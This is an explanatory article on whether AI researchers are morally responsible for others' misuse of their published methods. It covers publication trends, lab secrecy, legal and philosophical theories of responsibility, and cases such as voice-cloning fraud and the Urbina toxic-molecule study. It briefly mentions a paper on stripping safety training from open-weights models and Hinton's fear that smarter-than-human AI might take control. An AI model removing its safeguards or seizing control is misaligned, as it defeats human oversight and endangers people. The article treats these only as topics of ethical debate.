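# Are AI researchers responsible for what others do with their published methods? The publication debate and the Oppenheimer comparison

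## How AI research came to be published, and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusually open field of research. For decades, people who found a better way to build or train an AI system have posted a paper about it where anyone can read it, often with the code. People who mean harm can use this work too. Fraudsters, for example, clone voices with methods that came out of ordinary speech research. Some researchers now ask whether they share the blame when someone else deliberately uses their methods or models to cause harm (known as misuse), and whether they should keep some results to themselves. AI researchers are often compared to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

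The dispute is about publishing capability advances, which are research results that let AI systems do new things, or do existing things better or more cheaply. Nearly all of these advances are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a method that helps a program summarise medical notes also helps it summarise stolen email. Publication means making a result public at any level of detail, from the bare idea to the trained model, and the level matters a good deal.

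### From an idea to something anyone can run

An AI method usually appears first as a preprint, a paper that its authors post online before other scientists have reviewed it. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free server that began in 1991 and that physicists and mathematicians also rely on (CERN Courier, 2026). The paper may appear at a conference some months later. A few yearly conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, are as important in AI as leading journals are in other sciences. The authors may also post their code and data and, in some cases, the trained model itself.

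Each of these steps shares more of the research and lets more people use it. The idea alone is most useful to a rival laboratory, which has the staff and chips to work out the rest and mainly benefits from knowing that the approach works. A competent team with enough time can work from a full description of the method. Published code gives students and small companies a working program to start from.

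Researchers have measured how much sharing code helps others reproduce AI research, though on small samples. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier replication study in which researchers reproduced 6 of 7 AI papers that shared both code and data, but only 5 of 15 that shared data alone. It also cites a researcher who tried to rebuild the algorithms in 255 papers from scratch and succeeded with 63.4% of them. A determined expert can therefore often reproduce a method from the text alone, and withholding code probably slows such a person down without stopping them. Having the code doesn't guarantee success either, since investigators in another cited study could run the code of fewer than half of 601 computer science papers.

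Sharing a trained model is different from publishing a method. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the system performs well. Finding those numbers is the expensive part. When a developer makes the weights available for anyone to download, which is called releasing open weights, people can run the model without paying to train it or understanding the method.

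### Methods, models and tools

Publishing a method and releasing a model are therefore separate acts, and they leave whoever does them with different amounts of control. A company can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet through an API. It can then watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. If it releases the weights openly, it loses those powers, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Researchers who publish a method don't have those powers either, but a method does nothing until somebody builds and trains a system with it.

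Companies often do one without the other. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers, release open weights, yet scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of how much AI companies disclose about their systems and conduct. Much of the recent alarm is about models alone. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report on the American companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, draws on more than two dozen sources. An employee with that fear could still favour publishing a paper on training methods, or could oppose it because it would help others build a similar model.

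Methods themselves differ in how far they stand from any particular harm. Two of them, both very general, will serve as examples throughout.

Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The training program runs an example through the network and measures the error, E. It then uses the chain rule of calculus, working back from the last layer to the first, to find ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error changes with each weight w. Finally, it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, replacing w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. One backward pass gives the rates for all the weights, so training is feasible even with billions of them. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the technique in *Learning representations by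 back-propagating errors* (1986), although others had worked out versions of it before.

The transformer is a design for neural networks that handle sequences such as text. Most earlier designs read a sentence one word at a time. For each word or piece of a word, a transformer calculates how relevant the others in view are, then uses weights based on these scores to mix information from them into its representation of that word. Researchers call this step attention, and a transformer repeats it over many layers. During training, the calculations for all the words can run at the same time, so developers can spread the work over thousands of chips and use enormous amounts of text. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and tested it mainly on translation. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are based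 on it.

Published AI research varies in how much further work it takes to misuse. Decades of other people's work separate the 1986 paper on backpropagation from any present-day misuse, whereas a fraudster can use a program that copies a voice from a short recording on the day it is released. Plenty of research falls in between. For instance, a paper on how to remove the safety training from open-weights models describes a method and contains no finished tool, but a capable reader might need only an afternoon to build one.

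### How openness became the norm

AI researchers came to publish their work mostly out of custom and self-interest. A dated preprint lets a researcher prove who had the result first. Universities hire and promote largely on the basis of published papers. When technology companies began recruiting academics in large numbers in the 2010s, many of the recruits expected to keep publishing. Sharing code also earns researchers citations from the people who use it.

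Coakley and colleagues used language models to examine all 56,800 papers that five leading AI conferences published from 2014 to 2024. The yearly total rose from 1,206 to 12,026, though the increase is slightly overstated because one of the five did not meet in 2014. Among papers that report experiments, the share that pointed readers to open code rose from 13% to 69%, but the study did not check whether the code was complete. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019 to encourage good documentation, and most of the other conferences followed. Researchers had already started sharing code by then, and Coakley and colleagues found no statistical evidence that the checklists sped up the change.

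### How it narrowed

While the field as a whole was becoming more open, the companies with the most capable systems were disclosing less about them. The best-known turning point is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. Most of its roughly one hundred pages covered what the model could do and how OpenAI had tested it for risks. OpenAI said that the model was a transformer but, citing both competition and safety, left out its size, further details of its architecture, the hardware, the training data and the training method. Customers could use GPT-4, but the report did not give outsiders enough information to build it.

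Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a stronger tradition of publishing, so the Financial Times drew wide attention in April 2025 when it reported that the laboratory was holding papers back. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The passages in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) add that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." This is an unnamed employee discussing a hypothetical case, but the employee works for the company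 that published the transformer. A six-month delay is also much milder than not publishing, and its effect depends on how soon someone else would have found the same thing.

The conference records are consistent with this. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one author from industry has dropped notably since its peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a smaller fall in the share of top-conference papers with industry funding, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Yet since 2018 the remaining industry papers have been better documented than the academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, which seems plausible. If they are right, the rise in code sharing is no evidence of how openly the most valuable methods are shared,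 because nobody can count the papers that companies never submitted.

### What the leading laboratories publish in late 2026

The leading laboratories still publish a good deal. With a major new model they usually issue a system card, a document that describes test results, known risks and safeguards. Their staff also write papers on safety and on the inner workings of neural networks. But the laboratories mostly leave out the details of how they make their models.

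*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the clearest count. It covers 95 notable models from 2025, 87 of them from industry. Developers withheld the training code for 80 and made it fully open source for 4. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. API access was the most common form of release, with 45 models. For several of their largest systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training. The count uses a hand-picked list of models and data from February 2026, so it reflects the well-known systems and misses later releases.

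The average transparency score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also fell, from 58 out of 100 to 40 within a year. Companies were least open about training data, computing power and how their models are used after release. Part of the fall comes from stricter marking, since Stanford CRFM replaced some criteria and made others more demanding. It is harder to explain in this way why Google, OpenAI and four other companies earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Laboratories do differ, however, and Anthropic rose from fifth to second among the six companies that the index has scored every year.

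Reports from the second half of 2026 give no sign of a reversal. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a finding that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what independent testers of their models could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, describes how a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and announced it on social media with links that let anyone check it. Other mathematicians were writing about it within a day. Although the result was completely open, Hammersley points out that the most advanced models and the tools around them were available only to a select few, often people inside the companies.

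arXiv receives more papers than it can handle. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), in which the server announced a new limit. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit two new papers a month. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap and attributes the increase partly to AI tools, which make papers quicker to produce. It still received about 42,000 submissions that October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, and objects that the hours volunteer moderators can work now determine how much science enters the record.

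arXiv's cap is meant to limit the demands on its moderators' time, not to restrict dangerous knowledge. A researcher with a hazardous result can still post it as one of the two papers allowed each month. Although submissions are at a record high and AI papers have increased sixfold, the methods used to build the strongest models may still be unpublished.

### What people disagree about

Part of the dispute is about whether researchers are morally responsible when a stranger misuses a method they published. Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, has said that a part of him regrets his life's work. Others think that only the person who commits the harm is to blame, or that researchers share the blame only if they could foresee the harm.

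People also disagree about whether publishing changes what happens. If another group would have found the transformer within months, the 2017 paper may have done little more than bring its consequences forward by months. The leading companies' secrecy complicates the question, because an academic paper may describe a method they already use in private but may be the only way for everyone else to learn it.

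Oppenheimer ran a secret wartime project to build a weapon for a government, while Vaswani and his colleagues openly published a better way to translate sentences. People who compare AI researchers to Oppenheimer may mean his part in building the bomb, his later unease about it, or the wider predicament of physicists who saw what their discoveries could do. People disagree about whether any of these comparisons fits a researcher deciding whether to post a paper.

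## What it means to hold a researcher responsible for misuse

People who ask whether AI researchers are responsible for misuse can mean several things. Suppose a doctoral student publishes a better way to imitate a voice from a short recording and posts the code. Two years later, a fraudster uses it to call a retired teacher in her grandson's voice and talks her out of her savings. Is the student responsible?

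### Four senses of the word

The student is causally responsible if their work helped bring the fraud about. This carries no criticism, since a frost can be causally responsible for a failed harvest. Blame is a moral judgement that the student did wrong or was careless. Liability means that a court can punish the student or order compensation. The fourth sense of responsibility is a forward-looking duty to take care before any harm happens, or to help repair it afterwards. People can have this duty even if somebody else was at fault.

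People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and the car injures someone, the driver has caused the injury but doesn't deserve blame. Courts make employers pay for wrongs their employees commit, even when the employers did nothing to bring them about. *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such an employer as bearing the risk of what another person does.

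Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, divides responsibility into four parts: who is responsible, for what, to whom, and because of which duty. The duty connects the backward-looking senses of responsibility with the forward-looking one. For example, we hold parents responsible for a neglected child because they already had a duty to look after it. If Ehni is right, people who disagree about whether the student deserves blame largely disagree about which duties come with doing research.

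Much of the public argument doesn't separate these senses of responsibility. Rigley (2023), in *Oppenheimer As A Timely Warning to the AI Community*, calls it a "false perception" that people who create a technology may not be responsible for its use. This is persuasive as a point about taking care, but it doesn't follow that every creator deserves blame for every use.

### The argument for blame

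The case against the student has four premises:

1. The student contributed to the fraud.
2. The student foresaw this kind of harm, or should have.
3. The student could have acted otherwise.
4. The student had no sufficient justification for publishing.

If all four premises are true, the student shares the blame, though the fraudster may deserve far more of it. People who defend researchers usually deny one of the premises. Which one they deny matters, because they can no longer argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm once newspapers have reported that kind of misuse.

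### Contribution, and the person in between

Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works in most cases but fails in some well-known ones. For example, two hunters fire at the same moment and both hit a third man in the heart. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so under the test neither hunter caused his death.

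The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a better criterion in *Causation in the Law* (1959), which later writers refined. An act contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary member of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for that outcome. Each bullet belongs to such a set. By this criterion the student's code contributed to the fraud, even if the fraudster could have found another program. (Whether somebody else would have published the same method is a separate excuse.)

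That standard is so low that the telephone company meets it too, as does whoever posted the video from which the fraudster took the grandson's voice. Hart and Honoré therefore distinguished causes from background conditions. When a building burns down, we call the dropped match the cause, not the oxygen, because oxygen is normally there. They also gave special weight to human choice. A third party's "free, voluntary and informed act" breaks the chain of causation, in the wording that Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* quotes. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

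The English case of *R v Kennedy* (2007) shows how strong the doctrine can be. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. According to PastPaperHero, a study guide for law students, the House of Lords held that Kennedy had not legally caused the death, because the man had freely chosen to inject himself. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying the drug. A court can therefore convict someone of supplying something without treating them as the cause of the later harm. The fraudster chose to deceive the teacher at least as freely as the man in *Kennedy* chose to inject himself, and was better informed.

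The doctrine also fits how people ordinarily think. Summers reviews experimental psychology in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* and concludes that both of Hart and Honoré's main principles, abnormality and choice, are empirically well founded. Such experiments can show how people pick out causes, but not whether people are right to absolve the earlier contributor.

Gardner's entry describes a man who is stabbed and then drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. He was on the bridge because of the attack, so it is hard to see why the collapse should stop the stabbing from counting as a cause of his death. Gardner suggests that courts are partly deciding which risks a person ought to bear. They tend to make people bear more of the risk when they give others a *reason* to act than when they give them only an *opportunity*. This favours most researchers, because a published method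 gives a fraudster an opportunity but no new reason.

However, somebody else's free choice does not always break the chain of causation. In *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office* (1970), young offenders on a supervised outing to the seaside damaged some yachts. Their choices did not clear the government department in charge of them, because vandalism was predictable. Researchers do not have custody of their readers, as the department did of the offenders, but the case does suggest that the more predictable the misuse, the less a researcher can rely on the misuser's free choice as a defence.

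The philosopher Christopher Kutz offers a different reply in *Complicity* (2000). He considers the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where each of the thousands of airmen who took part could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him. Kutz thinks they are accountable anyway, because people who intentionally take part in a group's action share accountability for it, however little difference each of them makes, and other people's free choices don't excuse them.

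Kutz's principle is a weaker argument for holding AI researchers responsible than it may seem, because it applies only to people who take part in a common project. The student has no project in common with the fraudster and may never learn that the fraud happened. The principle applies to a programmer who knowingly builds tools for a fraud ring, but not obviously to someone who posts a general method for strangers to read.

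Ehni uses a looser idea of complicity, which comes in degrees. The most serious is consciously contributing to a wrong, followed by causing or encouraging another person to commit it, making third parties more tolerant of it, and disagreeing that it is wrong. He imagines a scientist who publishes a way to make bacteria more dangerous, which an attacker uses months later. The scientist did not take part in the attack or encourage it, but did create one of its preconditions. Ehni compares this to leaving a pile of stones in the street, which is normally innocent. It becomes negligent, though only to a low degree, if the person leaving them should have known that people nearby were looking for stones to throw through windows.

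This seems about right, and it means we can't judge blame by contribution alone, since nearly every published method eventually contributes to something bad. The student's blame depends mostly on what the student knew, or should have known, about the people looking for stones.

### What a researcher should foresee

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, applies the ordinary ideas of recklessness and negligence to scientists in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) reports that Douglas argues scientists have no moral exemption from either charge. The standard of comparison is their colleagues, so a researcher does not have to foresee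 what no competent person in the field could have foreseen.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Courts ask whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable, which is narrower than asking whether any misuse was. Anybody could have predicted that someone would misuse better speech software, but the same is true of pencils, and a test that broad would make every researcher negligent. The courts' test also doesn't require predicting this particular fraudster and teacher, which nobody could have done. A competent speech researcher could have named impersonation fraud on the day the voice program came out, whereas a slightly faster way to multiply matrices doesn't suggest any particular type of harm.

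The United States government draws a similar line for biology. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) quotes its definition, which says research is "of concern" if one can reasonably anticipate that others could directly misapply its products to pose a significant threat. The word "directly" excludes research that is still many steps away from any harm.

Researchers also have to consider how others are likely to use their work. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) examines scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without considering the likely uses at all. His case against it begins with a comparison to other trades. We expect arms makers to think about who buys their weapons, and we expect the same of firms that sell cleaning chemicals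 that people can also turn into illegal drugs. Such firms don't intend the misuse, which may weaken their duty to consider it, but most of us think they still have one. Thomas Douglas sees no obvious reason to treat knowledge differently, since people can also put it to good or bad use.

Good intentions are therefore only a partial defence. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that debates about AI and biology focus too much on researchers' intentions, and so overlook how risks arise as research circulates and other people repurpose it. The student meant no harm but could still have been careless.

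Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, wants precautions to begin early in an AI project because AI is so hard to govern later. Researchers can also change direction more easily at the start. By the time the paper is ready, several people know the method, and a degree or a promotion may depend on publishing it.

### Room to act differently

The student could almost certainly have acted differently. Ehni lists four possible duties for scientists whose work others might misuse: to stop the research, to look systematically for harmful applications and warn of them, to inform the authorities, or to keep the results secret. The student could also have described the method without releasing the finished program, or given banks time to prepare.

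Some researchers have much less say over what gets published. A junior author cannot stop the senior ones from submitting a paper, and an employee may have no control over what the company releases. They can still object, take their names off the work or resign. These steps are hard to take, and it would be harsh to blame someone as much for not resigning as for including a file they could have left out.

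### How much duty is reasonable

The last premise, that the researcher had no sufficient justification, divides people most. The American physicist Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in 1946 and had taught Oppenheimer at Harvard, took a position at one extreme. *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (Bridgman, 1946), a talk he gave in Boston that December and published in 1947, rejects the idea that scientists carry a special burden for the uses of their discoveries. Bridgman pointed out that nobody expects an iron miner to make sure that scrap from the iron he mines never reaches an enemy's arms factories. In 1948 he told *Time* magazine, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

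According to Jalloh, Heather Douglas finds two arguments in Bridgman. The strong one is that knowledge is worth any sacrifice, which neither she nor Jalloh finds tenable. The weaker one, which deserves an answer, is that a duty to answer for all the consequences would be so heavy that science could not work properly, and that this loss would be too great. A researcher who had to trace every use of every paper would have no time for anything else. Oppenheimer thought that scientists could take only a "very modest" responsibility for the fruits of their work (*Physics in the Contemporary World*, 1948).

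But Bridgman's argument rules out only a very demanding duty. A researcher can spend an afternoon thinking about who might misuse a program without endangering science. Bridgman's own conduct was also less absolute than his words. In March 1946 he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the planned atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, worried that scientists might allow an enormous gamble without doing everything they could to rule out disaster, and that the public would then turn against science. During the war he had measured how uranium and plutonium behave under extreme pressure, which helped in the design of the implosion bomb.

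Jalloh reconciles the two sides by reading Bridgman's claim as one about science alone. On this reading, only scientific values count when a scientist investigates and judges theories, but the same person may take on other duties as a citizen. This is a defensible view of how to weigh evidence, but it does little to excuse the student, because putting a working program on a public website is more than a judgement about evidence.

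The comparison with the miner is also limited. Miners are far removed from any weapon and cannot tell where their ore will go, while the chemical supplier in Thomas Douglas's example is much closer to one and can check a suspicious order. AI research ranges from one position to the other, so neither comparison fits all of it.

A more moderate defence appeals to a division of labour in which scientists make discoveries and others control their use. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin made this argument when he assigned the use and misuse of knowledge to "politicians, engineers and technologists". Thomas Douglas considers it the most promising defence of isolationism, but concludes that it justifies only a very weak form with little practical importance. The argument has an additional problem in AI, because anyone can download code the day it is published, often before any politician or engineer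 has had a chance to control its use.

John Forge holds nearly the opposite view from Bridgman. In *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), he argues that scientists are responsible for the outcomes they foresee or should have foreseen, as well as those they intend. Ignorance therefore excuses them only if it isn't their own fault. Forge derives this from the ordinary moral rule against harming people. In his view, scientists must not do research that leads to harm unless they can justify it, while doing research to prevent harm is admirable but optional.

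Forge has the stronger argument about whether the burden is special. The student is under the same rule as a builder or a pharmacist. But the rule is about harm that people do, and publishing something that a stranger later misuses is at best a borderline case of doing harm. It therefore matters how close the research is to a usable tool. In a separate article on how to define dual use, Forge distinguishes knowledge from artefacts, which are things made or prepared for a purpose. The student's paper is knowledge, while the downloadable program is closer to an artefact, and releasing it needs more justification.

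Frida Kuhlau and three colleagues at Uppsala University looked for a duty that working scientists could carry out. In *Taking Due Care* (2008), they propose that life scientists must act to prevent a harm when five conditions are met: preventing it is part of their professional responsibility, they are able to prevent it, the harm is reasonably foreseeable, it outweighs the benefits of the work, and there is no easier way to prevent it.

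By these conditions, scientists have no general duty to prevent bioterrorism, which is far beyond their ability. They do have some smaller duties. Kuhlau's later thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research* (2013), includes among these the duties to consider the possible negative implications of one's research and to report worrying activities. According to the Uppsala centre's Ethics Blog, she adds that researchers should be prepared to occasionally limit the spread of their results.

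The student meets most of the conditions for responsibility. Impersonation fraud was foreseeable, and holding back a polished program was easy. Whether the harm outweighs the benefits is less clear, because the same program might help people who have lost their voices to speak. The last condition is the weakest part of the scheme. Banks could perhaps stop the fraud more easily by delaying unusual transfers, which would mean the student isn't responsible, but the banks could make the same argument about the telephone companies.

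Kuhlau and colleagues later proposed a precautionary principle, under which the scientific community must take precautions wherever there is "serious and credible concern" about misuse. *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, reports that the philosopher Steve Clarke questions what the principle adds, since an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already count a serious and credible risk. The principle's main value may be in getting people to do that analysis at all.

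### The problem of many hands

Banks and telephone companies are only two of the parties involved. Others between the student and the teacher include a supervisor, a funder, the conference that accepted the paper, the website that hosts the code, and perhaps a volunteer who made the program easier to install. When so many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone who deserves the blame for it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, when he was writing about public officials.

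Biology has at least a rough system for sharing responsibility for misuse. Salloch describes how scientists choose their research, universities regulate it, professional societies write codes of conduct, publishers decide what appears, and governments control funding and dangerous materials. An AI researcher can post a preprint and code before most of these bodies have a chance to act.

A person's blame for a harm does not shrink merely because other people contributed to it. In common-law countries, each person who contributed substantially to a loss is normally liable for all of it, whatever the others did. A hired killer contributes just as much to the death as one who acts alone, even though someone else ordered it. Likewise, the student is not less to blame merely because forty other people handled the code.

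The number of people who act between publication and misuse matters indirectly. With each further step, the researcher can foresee and control less of what happens, which is a reason to blame the researcher less. That reason applies more strongly to someone who wrote one component that others combined with ten more than to the person who assembled the voice cloner.

The problem of many hands is less of an obstacle to forward-looking duties, because a group can arrange for somebody to check for misuse without first deciding who would be to blame. Ehni regards the scientist's duties as imperfect in Kant's sense, meaning they are real but leave room for judgement about when and how to fulfil them. He wants the scientific community to set up institutions that take as much of the load as possible off individuals. Kuhlau likewise says, in Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for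 research that can be used to harm* (2013), that scientists need organisational support and chances to develop ethical competence. A doctoral student with no training in the subject and nobody to ask is poorly placed to be the final check against misuse.

### Backpropagation, the transformer and a drug-discovery program

Backpropagation clearly meets the contribution test, since voice-cloning programs depend on it too. The case for blame fails because the misuse was not foreseeable. In 1986 most computer scientists doubted that neural networks would do much. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton recalls that almost everybody in the field thought they were nonsense. He also mentions that Alan Turing had written in the early 1950s about machines overtaking people. So a clever person could have imagined a general danger, but no competent colleague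 could have read the 1986 paper and named a type of misuse that it made likely.

The transformer is a less clear-cut case. The 2017 paper is much closer to today's chatbots, and its authors knew they were improving software that produces language. A careful colleague might have predicted better spam. Less than two years later, OpenAI held back a transformer model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Even so, the harms foreseeable in 2017 were modest compared with the obvious value of better translation, and it is hard to find much fault with the decision to publish.

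Researchers who publish a similar advance now can't use that defence, because fraud and hacking with language models are well documented and anybody in the field knows about them. They may still have a good justification for publishing, but they need to have thought about these misuses.

The third case differs because the researchers produced the harmful use themselves. A small company in North Carolina was using AI to search for new medicines. Hendrix (2022) recounts in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that organisers invited its scientists to consider security risks for a conference hosted by a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina and colleagues asked what would happen if they used their software to look for harmful molecules. Within hours it had proposed many that it rated as highly toxic, including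 known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them. They published a short account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 but withheld the details that would have helped someone repeat the work.

Urbina and colleagues foresaw the misuse, so their responsibility depends on whether they had good reason to publish and took enough care. They looked for a danger, warned of it and withheld the most hazardous part, which covers much of what Ehni and Kuhlau ask for. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presents the paper as a "wake-up call" to others in drug discovery. Still, publicising even the idea can be an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

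von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thinks that the whole alarm is overblown, given how many chemical warfare agents the world already has. If that is right, the warning was less urgent than it sounded, and publishing it was also less dangerous. On balance the authors' decision looks defensible. The more troubling detail is their admission that, in years of designing molecules by computer, they had not seriously considered misuse until the invitation came.

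### Hinton's regret

When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he distinguished two kinds of regret, in remarks quoted in Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024). One is the guilty regret people feel when they did something they knew they shouldn't do. The other is regret about something they would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. Hinton said he felt the second kind about his own work, because he feared that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control.

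He repeated this in Stockholm that December. According to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he said he had no guilty regret and added, "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," though he wished he had thought about safety earlier. Chelsea_Sun (2025) reports that a year later he said he had expected AI to be mainly good and hadn't been very aware of the risks, "and so I don't feel guilty."

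Hinton's account of guilt covers recklessness but leaves out negligence. A person can also be at fault for a risk they didn't notice but should have. This omission makes no difference for the work of the 1980s, because hardly anybody could have noticed the risk then. It matters more for the 2010s, when neural networks had begun to work very well and Hinton, by his own account, still assumed that superintelligence was too far off to worry about yet. Most of his colleagues assumed the same, so he passes Heather Douglas's test, which compares researchers with their peers. A weakness of the test is that a researcher can pass it by being as careless as the rest of the field.

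Hinton's second kind of regret resembles what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret in his 1976 essay "Moral Luck". Williams imagines a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Bystanders regret the death, but the driver feels something different because he did it, and he may want to make amends. His friends will rightly tell him that he is not to blame, yet we would think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

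Like the driver, Hinton regrets something he did himself, without admitting guilt. His regret also seems to have led him to leave Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. The driver can do nothing more for the dead child, but the disaster Hinton fears most has not happened and may never happen. Hinton and the researchers who came after him can still affect how things turn out, so their regret has more practical use than the driver's.

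## The excuse that somebody else would have done it

A year and a half before he won the Nobel Prize, Hinton had a simpler answer to his regret. In an interview that the *New York Times* published on 1 May 2023, he said it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from misusing AI. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He may have doubted this reason, since he called it an excuse. A researcher who gives this excuse can admit contributing to the harm, and even foreseeing it, but still deny being to blame.

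The argument has three steps:

1. Somebody else would have published the result anyway.
2. So my publishing it made no difference.
3. So I am not to blame for the misuse.

The first step is a question of fact, and evidence about how soon rival groups find the same thing bears on it. People tend to overlook that the other person must have published the result as well as found it, since a company that kept the method to itself would not have put it in a fraudster's hands. The step is plausible in Hinton's own case, since he and his co-authors weren't the first to work out backpropagation. But so few people believed in neural networks at the time that the next group might have needed years.

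The second and third steps raise ethical questions that history can't settle. Whether an act "made no difference" depends on what we count as a difference. We can compare what happened with what would have happened without the act. If a rival would have published six months later, the difference is small but real, and it matters to anybody defrauded in those six months. The third step assumes that people are to blame only for the difference they make. If so, when two hunters shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither hunter is to blame for his death.

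People also tend to apply the argument only to harm. If somebody else would have published the transformer anyway, then somebody else would also have made better machine translation possible. Researchers who use this argument to deny responsibility for misuse should also give up credit for the benefits, but few people decline credit because a rival was close behind.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams devised the best-known test of the excuse in *Against Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George says he opposes chemical warfare, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that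 the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

George has a better excuse than most researchers because, if he refuses the job, a particular person will take it and do more harm than he would. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, therefore thinks that George obviously should accept, so he has a duty to take the job, not just an excuse. Some AI developers reason similarly. Anthropic, for example, has argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

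Williams doubts that this is the right answer for George. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what we fail to stop others from doing, and he connects this with integrity, the unity between a person's convictions and actions. A new nerve agent would be the work of whichever chemist took the job and developed it, including George, even though someone else would have done it in his place.

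That is a serious objection to the third step of the excuse, but it doesn't make every researcher responsible for misuse. George would be working on weapons himself, whereas the student who published the voice-cloning program never set out to cheat anybody. Under Williams's own principle, the fraudster is mainly responsible for the fraud. The student is specially responsible for the decision to publish, and can't shift that responsibility to a rival who never had to make the decision.

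### When an act seems to make no difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover was more willing than Williams to judge acts by their results, yet he thought people accepted the excuse too easily. In his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", he points out that if the excuse were good in general, people could use it to defend almost any evil act, since even a hired killer or police torturer could say that someone else would take the job.

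Glover's main reply is that refusing has side effects. If a scientist turns down a weapons job and somebody else takes it, the scientist is free to look for more useful research, which the other applicant might not have chosen. A refusal on principle may also slightly change what colleagues think of such work, and the scientist can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. In AI, a student who decides against releasing a voice-cloning program could spend the time on software that detects cloned voices.

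He also describes what he calls spirals, in which one person's choice can have effects far beyond its immediate result because the number of people doing something affects whether others join in. For example, a small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, and so loses more. Similarly, each laboratory that withholds a dangerous result could make it easier for the next one to do so. But nobody can say in advance when a spiral will start or how quickly it will grow.

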